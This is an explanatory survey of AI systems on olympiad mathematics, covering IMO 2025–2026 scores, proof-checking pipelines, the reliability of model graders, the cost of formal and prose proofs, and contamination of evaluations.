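Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before answering. In an account quoted by Willison, Google said it trained the model on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model not optimized for the IMO. The model could reason for hours, compared with seconds for o1, the company's earlier reasoning model.

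The two scores come from different graders. Google DeepMind (2025) states that IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. SpaceDaily quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI, which had declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean, did not take part officially. Three former IMO medallists independently marked each of its proofs.

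Neither model solved Problem 6. Only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, and 55 others got partial marks. Epoch AI's *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were relatively easy, so the result did not show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a harder problem the year before. But AlphaProof had needed up to three days per problem and people to translate the problems into Lean, and the new models needed neither.

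### Writing, criticizing and repairing

The models that anyone could use in July 2025 were much weaker when they simply wrote out a solution. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got far better results from them by adding a procedure for finding and repairing mistakes:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of finding the answer, and if it cannot finish, it must present only the partial results it can prove.
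2. The model reviews its draft and improves it.
3. With new instructions, the model checks every step and writes a bug report. It must not repair anything at this stage.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution in light of the report, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five separate checks, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

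Step 2 is useful partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The second request gave it up to another 32,768 to continue the work.

The checker distinguishes between critical errors and gaps in justification. An example of a critical error given in its instructions is inferring from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, because 2 is not greater than 4. After a critical error, the checker skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof. If a step has only a gap, the checker treats that step's conclusion as true and continues.

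Five checks are much stricter than one if their mistakes are independent. A checker that misses a certain error 10% of the time would miss it in all five checks only once in 100,000 times. But the same model may misread the same step in the same way every time, in which case extra checks add little.

The procedure solved five of the six 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. In an earlier test by MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on mathematics, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% (about 13 points), Grok-4 21.4% (about 9) and GPT-5 38.1% (about 16). Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly, so the comparison does not equalize compute, and some of the gain may come from extra attempts. MathArena later ran the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a new contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%,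 compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

Moshkov and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. In the first round, the original Nemotron and its two specialist versions write 384 proofs per problem, following eight sets of instructions. Under one set, the models start with lemmas, and under another, they search for counterexamples. Each specialist then judges every proof eight times, and the program accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. If no proof passes, the program attaches critiques to up to 16 of the best, and the three models write 192 revised versions. This can continue for eight rounds. At the end, all three models mark the finalists on the IMO scale, and the program submits the one with the highest average.

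On a test set of 30 problems, the program had accepted proofs for 13 after the first round and 23 after a round of repairs. Adding attempts by a different model helped more than adding attempts by the same one. When the team doubled the reinforcement-trained model's first-round attempts from 128 to 256, the score rose from 135 to 139 out of 210. When they instead used about the same number of extra tokens on 64 attempts by the other specialist, it rose from 135 to 159.

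The acceptance rule has to balance the risk of accepting wrong proofs against the risk of rejecting correct ones. The team tested several rules on 300 proofs, using the marks of three models from other companies as the standard of correctness.

| Judges | Full-mark judgments needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Nemotron | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
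| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The strictest rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but this usually only slows the program down. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it, and the program can still submit it if it finds no better one. Accepting a wrong proof can end the search on that problem.

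At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own judges and the three outside models had estimated about 32. All the models had given too much credit to the same two proofs, so the weakness was not specific to Nemotron. The search continued past the deadline and found a better proof of Problem 6 after 8 hours and 25 minutes. Independent mathematicians gave that proof four points, though without the official marking scheme.

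### Full marks in July 2026

Richard Chen (2026) reported on 22 July, in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, that dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, said it had sent the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that no human had intervened. Companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit.

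The same article reports that Huawei's system, Celia, scored 42 points, but it cites only RedNote as the source for the account of official grading. Seven human contestants also received full marks.

Whether RedNote's result was the first perfect score by an AI depends on whether one counts AxiomProver's earlier Lean proofs of all six problems, which official graders had not marked. RedNote claimed only that no large language model had previously received a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process.

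Other perfect scores come from people who tested public models themselves. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, announced on LinkedIn that four systems had each scored 42. According to The Standard, they were Axiom's system, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic model was presumably Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model describes as the company's most capable generally available model that month. The Standard's article does not explain how Das ran the systems or who marked the proofs, so these scores are weaker evidence than official ones.

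Cline, which makes a coding agent, published its method along with its scores. Each of eight models was given the problem and told to submit its strongest complete solution, with no tools except one for submitting it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, including some in Lean. Every model had several attempts, and Cline counted its best score on each problem, so a model's total can combine proofs from different attempts.

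Two further tests help explain why the same model can get different scores. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared each company's own coding agent with AutoFyn, a harness that puts proofs through repeated criticism and revision. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a similar harness with separate sessions for solving, reviewing and verifying.

| Test on the 2026 IMO | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
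|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, best attempt on each problem | 42 | 41 | 35 | 21 |
| Company's own coding agent | 40 | 42 | – | 20.7 |
| AutoFyn | 42 | 42 | – | 32 |
| Humanize Olympiad Agents | – | – | 42 | – |

Claude Fable 5 lost its one point in Cline's test on Problem 3, where the graders gave it six. Hasan and colleagues use a different scale, on which a proof scores 7 if it is complete and 0 if an essential step is missing, so a nearly complete proof cannot lose just one point. The model also wrote different proofs in the two tests. Either the scale or the proofs could explain a one-point difference, and it is no evidence that Das's 42 was wrong.

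Kimi K3 lost three points on Problem 2 and four on Problem 6, which is harder to attribute to marking. The harness is the more likely reason. Cline's setup had no separate reviewer to return faulty proofs, whereas Humanize Olympiad Agents reviews and revises failed attempts. Its developers also report that Kimi K3 scored lower in a plain coding agent. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, gained more than 11 points in AutoFyn. Hasan and colleagues caution that the harnesses also differ in running time and tools, so the gain does not come from revision alone. Harnesses also have limits, since none of the 18 runs by the three weaker models in their test solved Problem 3.

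Scores also depend on how graders award partial credit. Cline awarded DeepSeek V4 Flash 30 points, one above the gold boundary. Of these, 21 came from full marks on three problems and nine from partial credit on Problems 2, 3 and 6. Under the scale that Hasan and colleagues used, the same proofs would have scored 21, two points below silver. Official graders might have given fewer than nine points of partial credit, since they gave Moshkov's team only one point each for its proofs of Problems 3 and 6.

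### How reliable the graders are

Experts often disagree about the exact mark for a flawed proof. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a certain number of points, such as a lemma used without justification. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions, within one point for 85%, and within two points for 94%. At the IMO, coordinators and team leaders discuss such differences until they agree, which makes an official mark more reliable than a single expert's.

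None of the 20 language models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. This result is still better than in spring 2025, when automatic grading failed in *Proof or Bluff?* even though the judge had a correct solution and the marking scheme.

A grader may do better if it considers several possible marks. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then judge how fair each argument was. The model returned most often to the marks that seemed promising or uncertain. Its grading error was 14% lower than that of an earlier automatic grader.

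Researchers usually test such graders by comparing their marks with human marks on the same proofs. IMO-Bench, a collection from Google DeepMind, includes 60 proof problems with detailed marking schemes and a separate set of human-graded solutions. Many uses of a grader do not need the exact mark. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats 6 or 7 points as a pass and measures how often a model and a human agree on passing a proof. The model may award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. This kind of test is more relevant to a claim that a model solved a problem than to a gold-medal score that depends on partial credit.

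Using several graders helps catch mistakes. In MathArena's procedure, which Moshkov and colleagues adapted, three models mark each proof. If their marks differ by no more than two points, the lowest counts. Otherwise, all three see one another's assessments and mark the proof again, and the lowest new mark counts. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, warn that model judges can still be biased, for instance towards proofs written by the same model.

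MathArena no longer ranks models on school and university competitions, partly because the best models do too well on them. In one of its new tests, MathArena asks models to prove statements from research that later turned out to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so no proofs need grading. In 168 responses to the August 2026 version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported that it could not prove it in the other 91. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, claimed to have proved some of the false statements.

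### A false proof that passed every check

A model's mistake is often a single sentence in an otherwise convincing argument. Moshkov and colleagues describe a 2026 attempt at one of their test problems, which asked for the best possible value of a quantity. The proof wrongly assumed that rearranging the columns would not change the problem, and a counterexample showed that the value it gave was not the best possible.

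A much simpler problem allows the same mistake. In a row of three squares, the most that can be marked without marking two neighbours is two, the first and the third. Someone could wrongly conclude that only one can be marked by arguing that the order of the columns doesn't matter, so the marked squares can be moved to the left, where two of them would be neighbours. The first step is wrong because moving the columns changes which squares are neighbours, but the rest of the argument is correct.

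Moshkov and colleagues' false proof, whose error leaves nothing proved, received full marks in all 24 judgments from the three Nemotron models. The jury of models from other companies gave it 0. A stricter voting rule among the Nemotron judges could not have caught the error, because their vote was already unanimous. Another accepted proof lost only one point, for a small and easily repaired slip in its use of "for all" and "there exists".

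### What prose gains and loses

A model that works in prose can start from the problem as the contest prints it, so it cannot fail because of a mistranslation into Lean or a definition missing from Mathlib. It can also take larger steps. In Problem 1 of 2026, a sentence or two is enough to explain to a human marker why Confucius must run out of moves. In Lean, the prover has to define a quantity that decreases with every move, prove that it does, and prove that it cannot decrease forever.

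A proof in ordinary language can be convincing but wrong, a disadvantage that becomes more serious as problems get harder. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by others. A proof checked in Lean would have removed this doubt, provided the theorem was stated correctly.

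Software can check parts of a prose proof. When a proof claims that a certain value is the best possible, AutoFyn tests small cases for a counterexample. When it contains a calculation, an algebra program looks for a discrepancy. Testing small cases might have exposed the false proof about columns. These tests can refute a step but cannot establish that the whole argument is sound. Hasan and colleagues consider such tests sufficient for olympiad problems, where the individual claims are concrete enough to test, but they expect research-level proofs to need a proof assistant such as Lean.

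## What a solved problem costs, and how to compare methods fairly

A proof that Lean has checked is more certain than a proof in prose, but it costs more to produce. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, checked proofs of all six problems from the 2026 IMO cost about $48, while prose proofs cost between $3 and $20. Such prices depend heavily on what people include, and some leave out failed attempts. Many papers give no price, only a number of attempts or GPU-days.

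### From one attempt to many

Suppose a prover solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* = 0.1 and each attempt costs $5, a 95% chance of a proof requires 29 attempts and a budget of $145. If the prover stops at its first success, the average bill is about $48, because success often comes early. With *p* = 0.01, a 95% chance requires 299 attempts and a budget of $1,495.

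A prover's pass@k score is the share of problems it solves within *k* attempts. To estimate it, researchers often run the prover more than *k* times on each problem and calculate what fraction of the possible groups of *k* attempts include a success. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, there are 560 possible groups of three attempts, and 220 of them contain only failures. The pass@3 estimate for that problem is 340/560, or 61%.

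The formula applies to a single problem and can give a badly wrong answer when used with an average success rate. A prover that has a 10% chance on each of ten problems will probably solve nine or all ten with 29 attempts at each. A prover that always solves one of the ten and never solves the others also averages 10%, but more attempts don't help it. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, saw a similar result when they tested 14 models on two sets of 50 theorems. Two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved no more theorems with 32 attempts than with one. The team suspects that a randomness setting had not taken effect, so the models kept writing nearly the same proof.

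### Failures and the meaning of "one attempt"

A realistic price for a solved problem has to include failed attempts, because nobody knows in advance which attempts will fail. If a prover solves five out of ten problems for $10 each and spends $100 on each of the other five before stopping, the whole job costs $550, or $110 per solution rather than $10.

The difference can be just as large in practice. On FormalQualBench, the set of doctoral-level theorems, h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $44 per proved theorem, following the benchmark's convention of counting only successes. The nine theorems it proved cost about $395 in total, but it spent $6,000 on the group theory theorem it failed to prove.

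The number of attempts is no better a measure of work. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its plan, while one by Requena and colleagues' minimal agent can include 50 rounds of proof and feedback. In h1, single attempts that ended in an accepted proof took up to 95 hours and 1,123 rounds. Results for all three systems are reported as pass@1.

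On PutnamBench, the minimal agent and Hilbert had nearly the same pass@1 scores, 54.7% and 55.9%. But Hilbert used about 450 times as many tokens per problem, 1,880 million compared with 4.2 million.

### Converting tokens and GPU-days

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, at different rates for text the model reads and text it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million tokens of new input and $30 per million tokens of output, which includes its reasoning. A model that works over many turns also has to reread the conversation at each turn. If the provider has cached the earlier text, rereading it with GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.50 per million tokens.

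Suppose a run reads a million new tokens, rereads ten million from the cache and writes 200,000. The bill is $5 + $5 + $6 = $16, compared with $61 without the cache. The same run would cost 22 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash, though a weaker model may need many more tokens to find a proof, or may never find one.

Because of these different rates, total token counts can be misleading about cost. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 and the minimal agent with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 Putnam problems. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, h1 used about 24 million tokens per problem and the minimal agent about 10 million. But at the model's list prices, those tokens cost about $5 for h1 and about $20 for the minimal agent. Most of h1's tokens were cached input, whereas the minimal agent repeatedly wrote whole new proofs.

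Developers who run their own hardware usually report computing time. Multiplying the GPU-hours by an hourly rental rate gives a price. Requena and colleagues list a budget of ten days per problem on an Nvidia H20 GPU, or 240 GPU-hours, for the ByteDance prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025).

The rental price of the H100, a better-known Nvidia chip, can stand in for the H20's. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At those rates, Seed-Prover 1.5's budget comes to $408 to $564 per problem. The H20 is slower and made for the Chinese market, so the real price was probably lower. A lighter setting, which takes about 0.4 GPU-days per problem according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5*, would cost $16 to $23.

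The price also depends on who owns the machines. Klingner and colleagues' computing cluster cost them $0.90 per GPU-hour, and they estimate that others would pay about $3.48 on the open market. Ten GPU-days would cost $216 at their rate and about $835 at the market rate.

### Prices for olympiad problems

The table applies these conversions to several of the methods. The HAGeo price is based on a rent of 5 cents an hour per processor core, and the prices for Seed-Prover 1.5 and the Nemotron ensemble use the H100 rates. Times for the 2026 Lean proofs are totals over all six problems.

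| Method | Hardware or model | Time | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAGeo | 64 processor cores | Up to 1.5 hours per problem | Up to $4.80 per problem | 28 of 30 IMO geometry problems |
| AlphaProof, IMO 2024 | Google's AI chips, number unknown | 2 to 3 days per solved problem | Unknown | 3 of 5 problems outside geometry, in Lean |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | H20 GPUs | 10 GPU-days per problem | $408 to $564 per problem | 87.9% of PutnamBench |
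| Nemotron ensemble, IMO 2026 | Three NVIDIA models | 1,464 GPU-hours in total | $2,500 to $3,400 for the paper | 30 points, in prose |
| AxiomProver, IMO 2026 | Unknown | 1,496 minutes | Unknown | 6 of 6, in Lean |
| h1, IMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,005 minutes | $326 for the paper | 6 of 6, in Lean |
| Humanfia, IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 498 minutes | $127 for the paper | 6 of 6, in Lean |
| h1, IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 minutes | $48 for the paper | 6 of 6, in Lean |
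| Das, IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | About $20 for the paper | 42 points, in prose |
| Cline, IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | $17.20 for the paper | 41 points, in prose |
| Cline, IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | $3.23 for the paper | 42 points, in prose |
| Cline, IMO 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Unknown | $0.12 for the paper | 30 points, in prose |

HAGeo solved the geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 within 20 seconds each, which would cost less than two cents per problem on the 64-core machine. At the other extreme, AlphaProof's largest budget in the tests on past IMO problems was 500 TPU-days per problem, which would cost $12,000 even at a hypothetical $1 per hour for each chip.

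Like h1, Humanfia runs a language model in a simple loop until Lean accepts the proof. But it starts a new session each round, so it loses the benefit of the cache. With the same model, Humanfia cost $21.23 per problem, compared with $8.07 for h1. Humanfia's time is an undercount because it includes only the calls to the model.

A model with a lower price per token does not always produce cheaper proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs at most $4 per million tokens of new input and $18 per million tokens of output, less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet its proofs in h1 cost $54.37 per problem, almost seven times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and took more than twelve times as long. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol also cost less than Kimi K3, which scored 35 points for $5.13, although DeepSeek V4 Flash was far cheaper than either.

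### The extra price of a formal proof

GPT-5.6 Sol has solved all six problems both in Lean and in prose, so its results give a rough estimate of how much more Lean proofs cost. At h1's price, the Lean proofs cost about 15 times as much as Cline's prose proofs and about 2.4 times as much as Das's. At Humanfia's price, they would cost 39 and 6.4 times as much.

The factor of 15 is probably too high for most purposes. Cline's price covers only the model's best run. It also excludes the grading, which two other models did using reference solutions. Someone with a new problem would have no such solutions, and would have to pay for more attempts and for checks to find out which proof to trust. Five runs at Cline's price would cost $16 before any checking. The price of h1 includes all its failed drafts, and Lean's final check makes a separate grader unnecessary.

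The formal price may also be too low, because h1 started from Lean statements that Axiom had prepared and its price leaves out the translation. If those statements included the answers to Problems 3, 4 and 5, h1 also had less to work out than a contestant. Das's figure has no breakdown, so it may include several attempts or a lot of checking.

All these comparisons use only six problems, so one lucky or unlucky search can change the total. But the price of h1 was fairly stable. A second version, which summarized its progress after 50 turns instead of 200, cost $50 for the paper. For someone who wants a reliable prose proof, a factor of two or three seems more realistic than 15.

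### Falling prices on PutnamBench

PutnamBench has 672 problems, so the average cost of solving one depends less on luck. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reported 637 solutions in December, at an average of $54 and five hours per solved problem. The most expensive solution cost $377. The company's next result, from January 2026, is a useful starting point for comparing prices over the year.

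| Date in 2026 | System | Solved, of 672 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 per solved problem |
| June | Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 | $0.44 |
| July | Goedel-Architect with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 |
| August | Aleph Prover | 672 | $74 |
| August | Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 |
| October | h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 |
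| October | h1 with GPT-5.5 and extra attempts | 672 | $17.86 |

For provers that solve nearly every problem in the set, the price per solved problem fell by a factor of about seven, from $68 in January to $9.17 in October. The real fall was slightly larger, because the January figure leaves out what Aleph spent on problems it failed to solve. Prices fell even faster for provers that solve about three quarters of the set. In November 2025, Aleph solved 500 of the 660 problems at $23 per solved problem, about 50 times Goedel-Architect's price in June.

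Better programs explain part of the fall in price. Humanfia and h1 each solved 670 problems with GPT-5.5, but Humanfia's average cost was $44.60, almost five times h1's. Newer models also lower the cost. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, h1 solved 81 at $113 per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 at $38 per problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Putnam prices may also have fallen because solutions to old contest problems entered the models' training data, an effect that Moalla and colleagues could not measure.

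The last few problems can cost almost as much as all the rest. After h1 had solved 670 problems for about $6,160 in total, Moalla and colleagues ran eight more attempts at each of the remaining two. One problem had a faulty Lean statement, and after the benchmark's maintainers corrected it, seven of the eight attempts succeeded. On the other problem, one attempt succeeded. These two solutions raised the score from 99.7% to 100% and nearly doubled the total cost. They added an estimated $5,839, even assuming that all eight attempts at a problem stopped as soon as one had spent enough to succeed.

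### Better tools for the same model

Many attempts fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. On a Putnam problem from 1972, the minimal agent with Gemini 3 Flash used up its $20 budget on 287 drafts. Lean rejected 175 of them because they imported a nonexistent part of the Mathlib library, and another 84 because of syntax errors. With the same model, h1 solved the problem for 15 cents after 20 small edits. It loads all of Mathlib automatically, which rules out the import error.

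The model also solves more problems when it has tools to look things up and test ideas. On the set of 100 Putnam problems, h1 with Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 when it could only edit and check its file, and 69 when it could also search Mathlib, inspect definitions and run small experiments. Adding any one of these tools alone brought most of the gain, and removing any one from the full set made little difference.

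More reasoning before each step can lower the total cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 problems in h1 at its low reasoning setting, for $20.63 each. At the high setting it solved 99 for $5.34 each, because it made far fewer attempts that Lean rejected. Requena and colleagues found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the results as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less.

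A long conversation is cheap to reread but can make a model less effective. h1 with Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of the 100 problems when it summarized its work and started a new conversation after every turn. It solved 72 with ten turns per conversation, at about half the price per solution, but only 60 with 200 turns.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Independent attempts at a problem repeat work that a single long attempt can build on. The *Seed Prover Announcement* reports that Seed-Prover, by revising its drafts, replaced 8,192 separate attempts at Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO with at most 64 drafts.

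Moalla and colleagues compared the two approaches on five open Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 throughout. One long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Three parallel attempts, each with a smaller budget, cost $202 to do at least as well. But with larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. On Problem 152, for example, six attempts together succeeded 94.2% of the time for $535. A single attempt can get stuck on a bad idea, and a fresh start gives the model a chance to avoid it.

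Moalla and colleagues also give an imaginary case in which repetition is clearly better. Each attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1. Otherwise it spends $100 and has a 50% chance of finding one. A single attempt costs $20.80 on average and succeeds 90% of the time. If two attempts run side by side and both stop as soon as one succeeds, there is a 96% chance that at least one finds a quick proof, for $2 in total, and a 4% chance that both run to the end, for $200. The average cost falls to $9.92, and the chance of success rises to 99%. Repetition is a good choice when the cost of an attempt varies this much, because a quick success in one attempt avoids paying for a slow search in the other.

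Feedback can even lower a model's score if the model sees too little of its earlier work. Klingner and colleagues compared 32 independent proofs with 32 successive revisions, in which each model saw only its latest proof and Lean's response. On miniF2F problems, revision raised the score by an average of 7.7 percentage points. On miniCTX, where theorems come with their own definitions and lemmas, it lowered the score by an average of 1.4 points. With revision, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points on miniCTX, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 24. Each set had only 50 problems, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but they show that the better method can depend on the model and the problems.

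### Stopping hopeless attempts

Most provers give every lemma the same number of attempts, however badly the first ones go. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, replaced the fixed limit with an estimate. Their prover splits a problem into lemmas and works on them in turn. After each failure, starting with the second, a small statistical model estimates the chance *q* that another attempt will succeed, and the cost *c* of making it. The prover tries again only if

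*q* − λ*c* > 0,

where λ is the chance of success that each unit of cost must buy. If λ is 1% per dollar, for example, a $2 attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 2%. When the prover gives up on a lemma, it drops the whole plan and makes a new one.

The estimate of *q* uses the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied Lean's error messages are. The team trained it on 42 Putnam problems and tested it on 43 others, using stored proof attempts. For the same success rate, using the estimate took 28.2% less compute on average than a fixed limit. At one setting, the prover solved 43.7% of the problems instead of 44.0%, with 29% less compute. The team repeated the test with 16 different divisions of the problems and found an average saving of 24.1%, which is a better guide to what others could expect.

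A much simpler rule, stopping after five identical errors in a row, was hardly better than a fixed limit. A version given the true chance of success for each lemma saved 71.9%, so better estimates could save much more. The study included only problems that a larger prover had already solved. Stopping early should save more on a set that also contains impossible problems and faulty statements.

### Avoiding false proofs in prose

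Systems that write proofs in prose waste compute when they keep refining a wrong one. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognitive well" to mean a wrong solution that both the solver and the grader have come to accept. The paper cites a test of Huang and Yang's procedure on 30 hard proof problems from IMO-Bench. For 28 of them, the procedure produced a proof that passed all five of its own checks, but most of those proofs were completely wrong.

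The system handles doubtful claims by taking them out of the proof and testing them separately. It writes four proofs at a time. If none passes three strict checks, a model lists the unproved claims on which the best ones depend. It turns each claim into a separate problem, together with its opposite. Copies of the model that have not seen the original proof then try to prove both. If one of them proves the opposite, the system tells the next round of solvers that the idea fails. One solver in each round starts from scratch, in case all the others are taking a wrong approach.

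With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system earned 87.6% of the points on the 30 problems, by automatic grading, at an average cost of about $9 per problem. Dang and colleagues compare this with DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialized model that earned 61.9% at an estimated $3,000 per problem. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the $3,000 is the price of a maximum budget of 8 billion tokens, not an average, and the two systems use different models.

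A test using only Gemini 2.5 Pro gives better evidence. The full system earned 55% of the points. Without the separate claims, it earned 34.3%, even though it could use up to 2.1 million tokens on every problem, as many as the full system used on its hardest one. Checking a doubtful claim separately was evidently a better use of tokens than writing and grading additional complete proofs.

### The cost of training

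None of these prices shows what it cost to create the prover. The price of a token may cover part of the cost of training the model, but companies do not publish how much. A price based on rented GPUs covers none of the training cost.

The training compute per problem depends on how many problems people use the prover for. AlphaProof's main training and the translation of its practice problems took about 180,000 TPU-days. That is 30,000 TPU-days per problem when divided among the six problems of one contest, but only a little over four TPU-hours per problem when divided among a million. A small prover can take much less compute to train. NanoProof took 244 GPU-hours, about as much as Seed-Prover 1.5 may use on a single problem, but it is too weak for the IMO.

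Training costs matter most to a research group that has to build its own prover. In geometry, HAGeo needs no training, whereas TongGeometry's preparation used 10,368 processor cores for 30 days. At 5 cents per core-hour, that costs about $373,000, which would pay to run HAGeo to its time limit on almost 78,000 problems.

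## What success shows about reasoning, and what it does not

A student who scores 42 at the IMO can clearly reason about mathematics, and most people would expect that student to do well in research and other difficult work. Concluding the same about a program requires four assumptions: that it had not already seen the solutions, that it did more than try huge numbers of possibilities, that contest problems resemble the rest of mathematics, and that skill in mathematics carries over to other work. People don't usually check these assumptions for a student, but any of them can fail for a program.

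### Problems a model may have seen

Solutions to old IMO problems circulate online, so a model tested on these problems may already have trained on them, which is called contamination. The paper *MathArena* (2025) describes a less obvious form, in which a developer may keep the problems out of the training data but use scores on them to choose between versions of a model. This also fits the model to the test.

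The MathArena team found strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 AIME, which may have inflated the scores. It therefore tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out. Contest organisers check their problems for originality, so a close copy is unlikely to be online. One of the first contests MathArena used, the SMT, published its 53 problems well after the leading models had come out, so contamination can't explain the 88.7% that OpenAI's o4-mini scored on them. The top 1% of human participants scored 77.0%.

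New contests are small, however. If a model solves 80% of such problems in the long run, the typical random error in its score is about 16 percentage points on a six-problem contest, but only 1.5 points on the 672 problems of PutnamBench. The PutnamBench score may partly measure memory, though. A new contest avoids this problem but gives only a rough score, so several new contests are much better evidence than one.

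Researchers can also take a known problem and change it. For positive *x*, the smallest value of *x* + 1/*x* is 2, at *x* = 1. Replacing 1/*x* with 9/*x* changes the answer to 6 but leaves the method the same. Requiring *x* to be at least 2 in the original problem is a bigger change, because *x* = 1 is no longer allowed and the smallest value becomes 2.5. A model that repeats the familiar solution will still answer 2.

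Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) made the milder kind of change in *Putnam-AXIOM*, using a program to alter the variables and constants in 100 Putnam problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model they tested, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variants. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed 279 hard school problems so that the original solutions no longer worked, and o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In 2026, every formal prover that Leang and colleagues tested scored lower on their altered version of miniF2F than on the original.

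Some of these losses may have occurred because the altered problems were harder. The two OpenAI models also date from 2024, so their losses are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models. For current models, full marks on a new olympiad paper are stronger evidence. Moalla and colleagues count the 2026 IMO as unseen by any model released before it. Such a model can still rely on methods it has seen, like substituting simple values into a functional equation or looking for an invariant in a game, but students also learn those methods from old problems.

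### Blind search or good choices

A program can solve a new problem without anything that resembles insight. AlphaGeometry used a language model to choose points to add to a diagram, and its published score was 25 of the 30 standard geometry problems. Duan and colleagues recount that the AlphaGeometry team also tested hand-written rules, such as adding the midpoint of *AD* if the diagram already has the midpoints of *AB* and *CD*, and that these rules solved 18. Duan and colleagues also solved 25 by adding points at random, which showed how little the choice of points mattered. Without that test, the model's lead over the rules would have looked like evidence of learned intuition.

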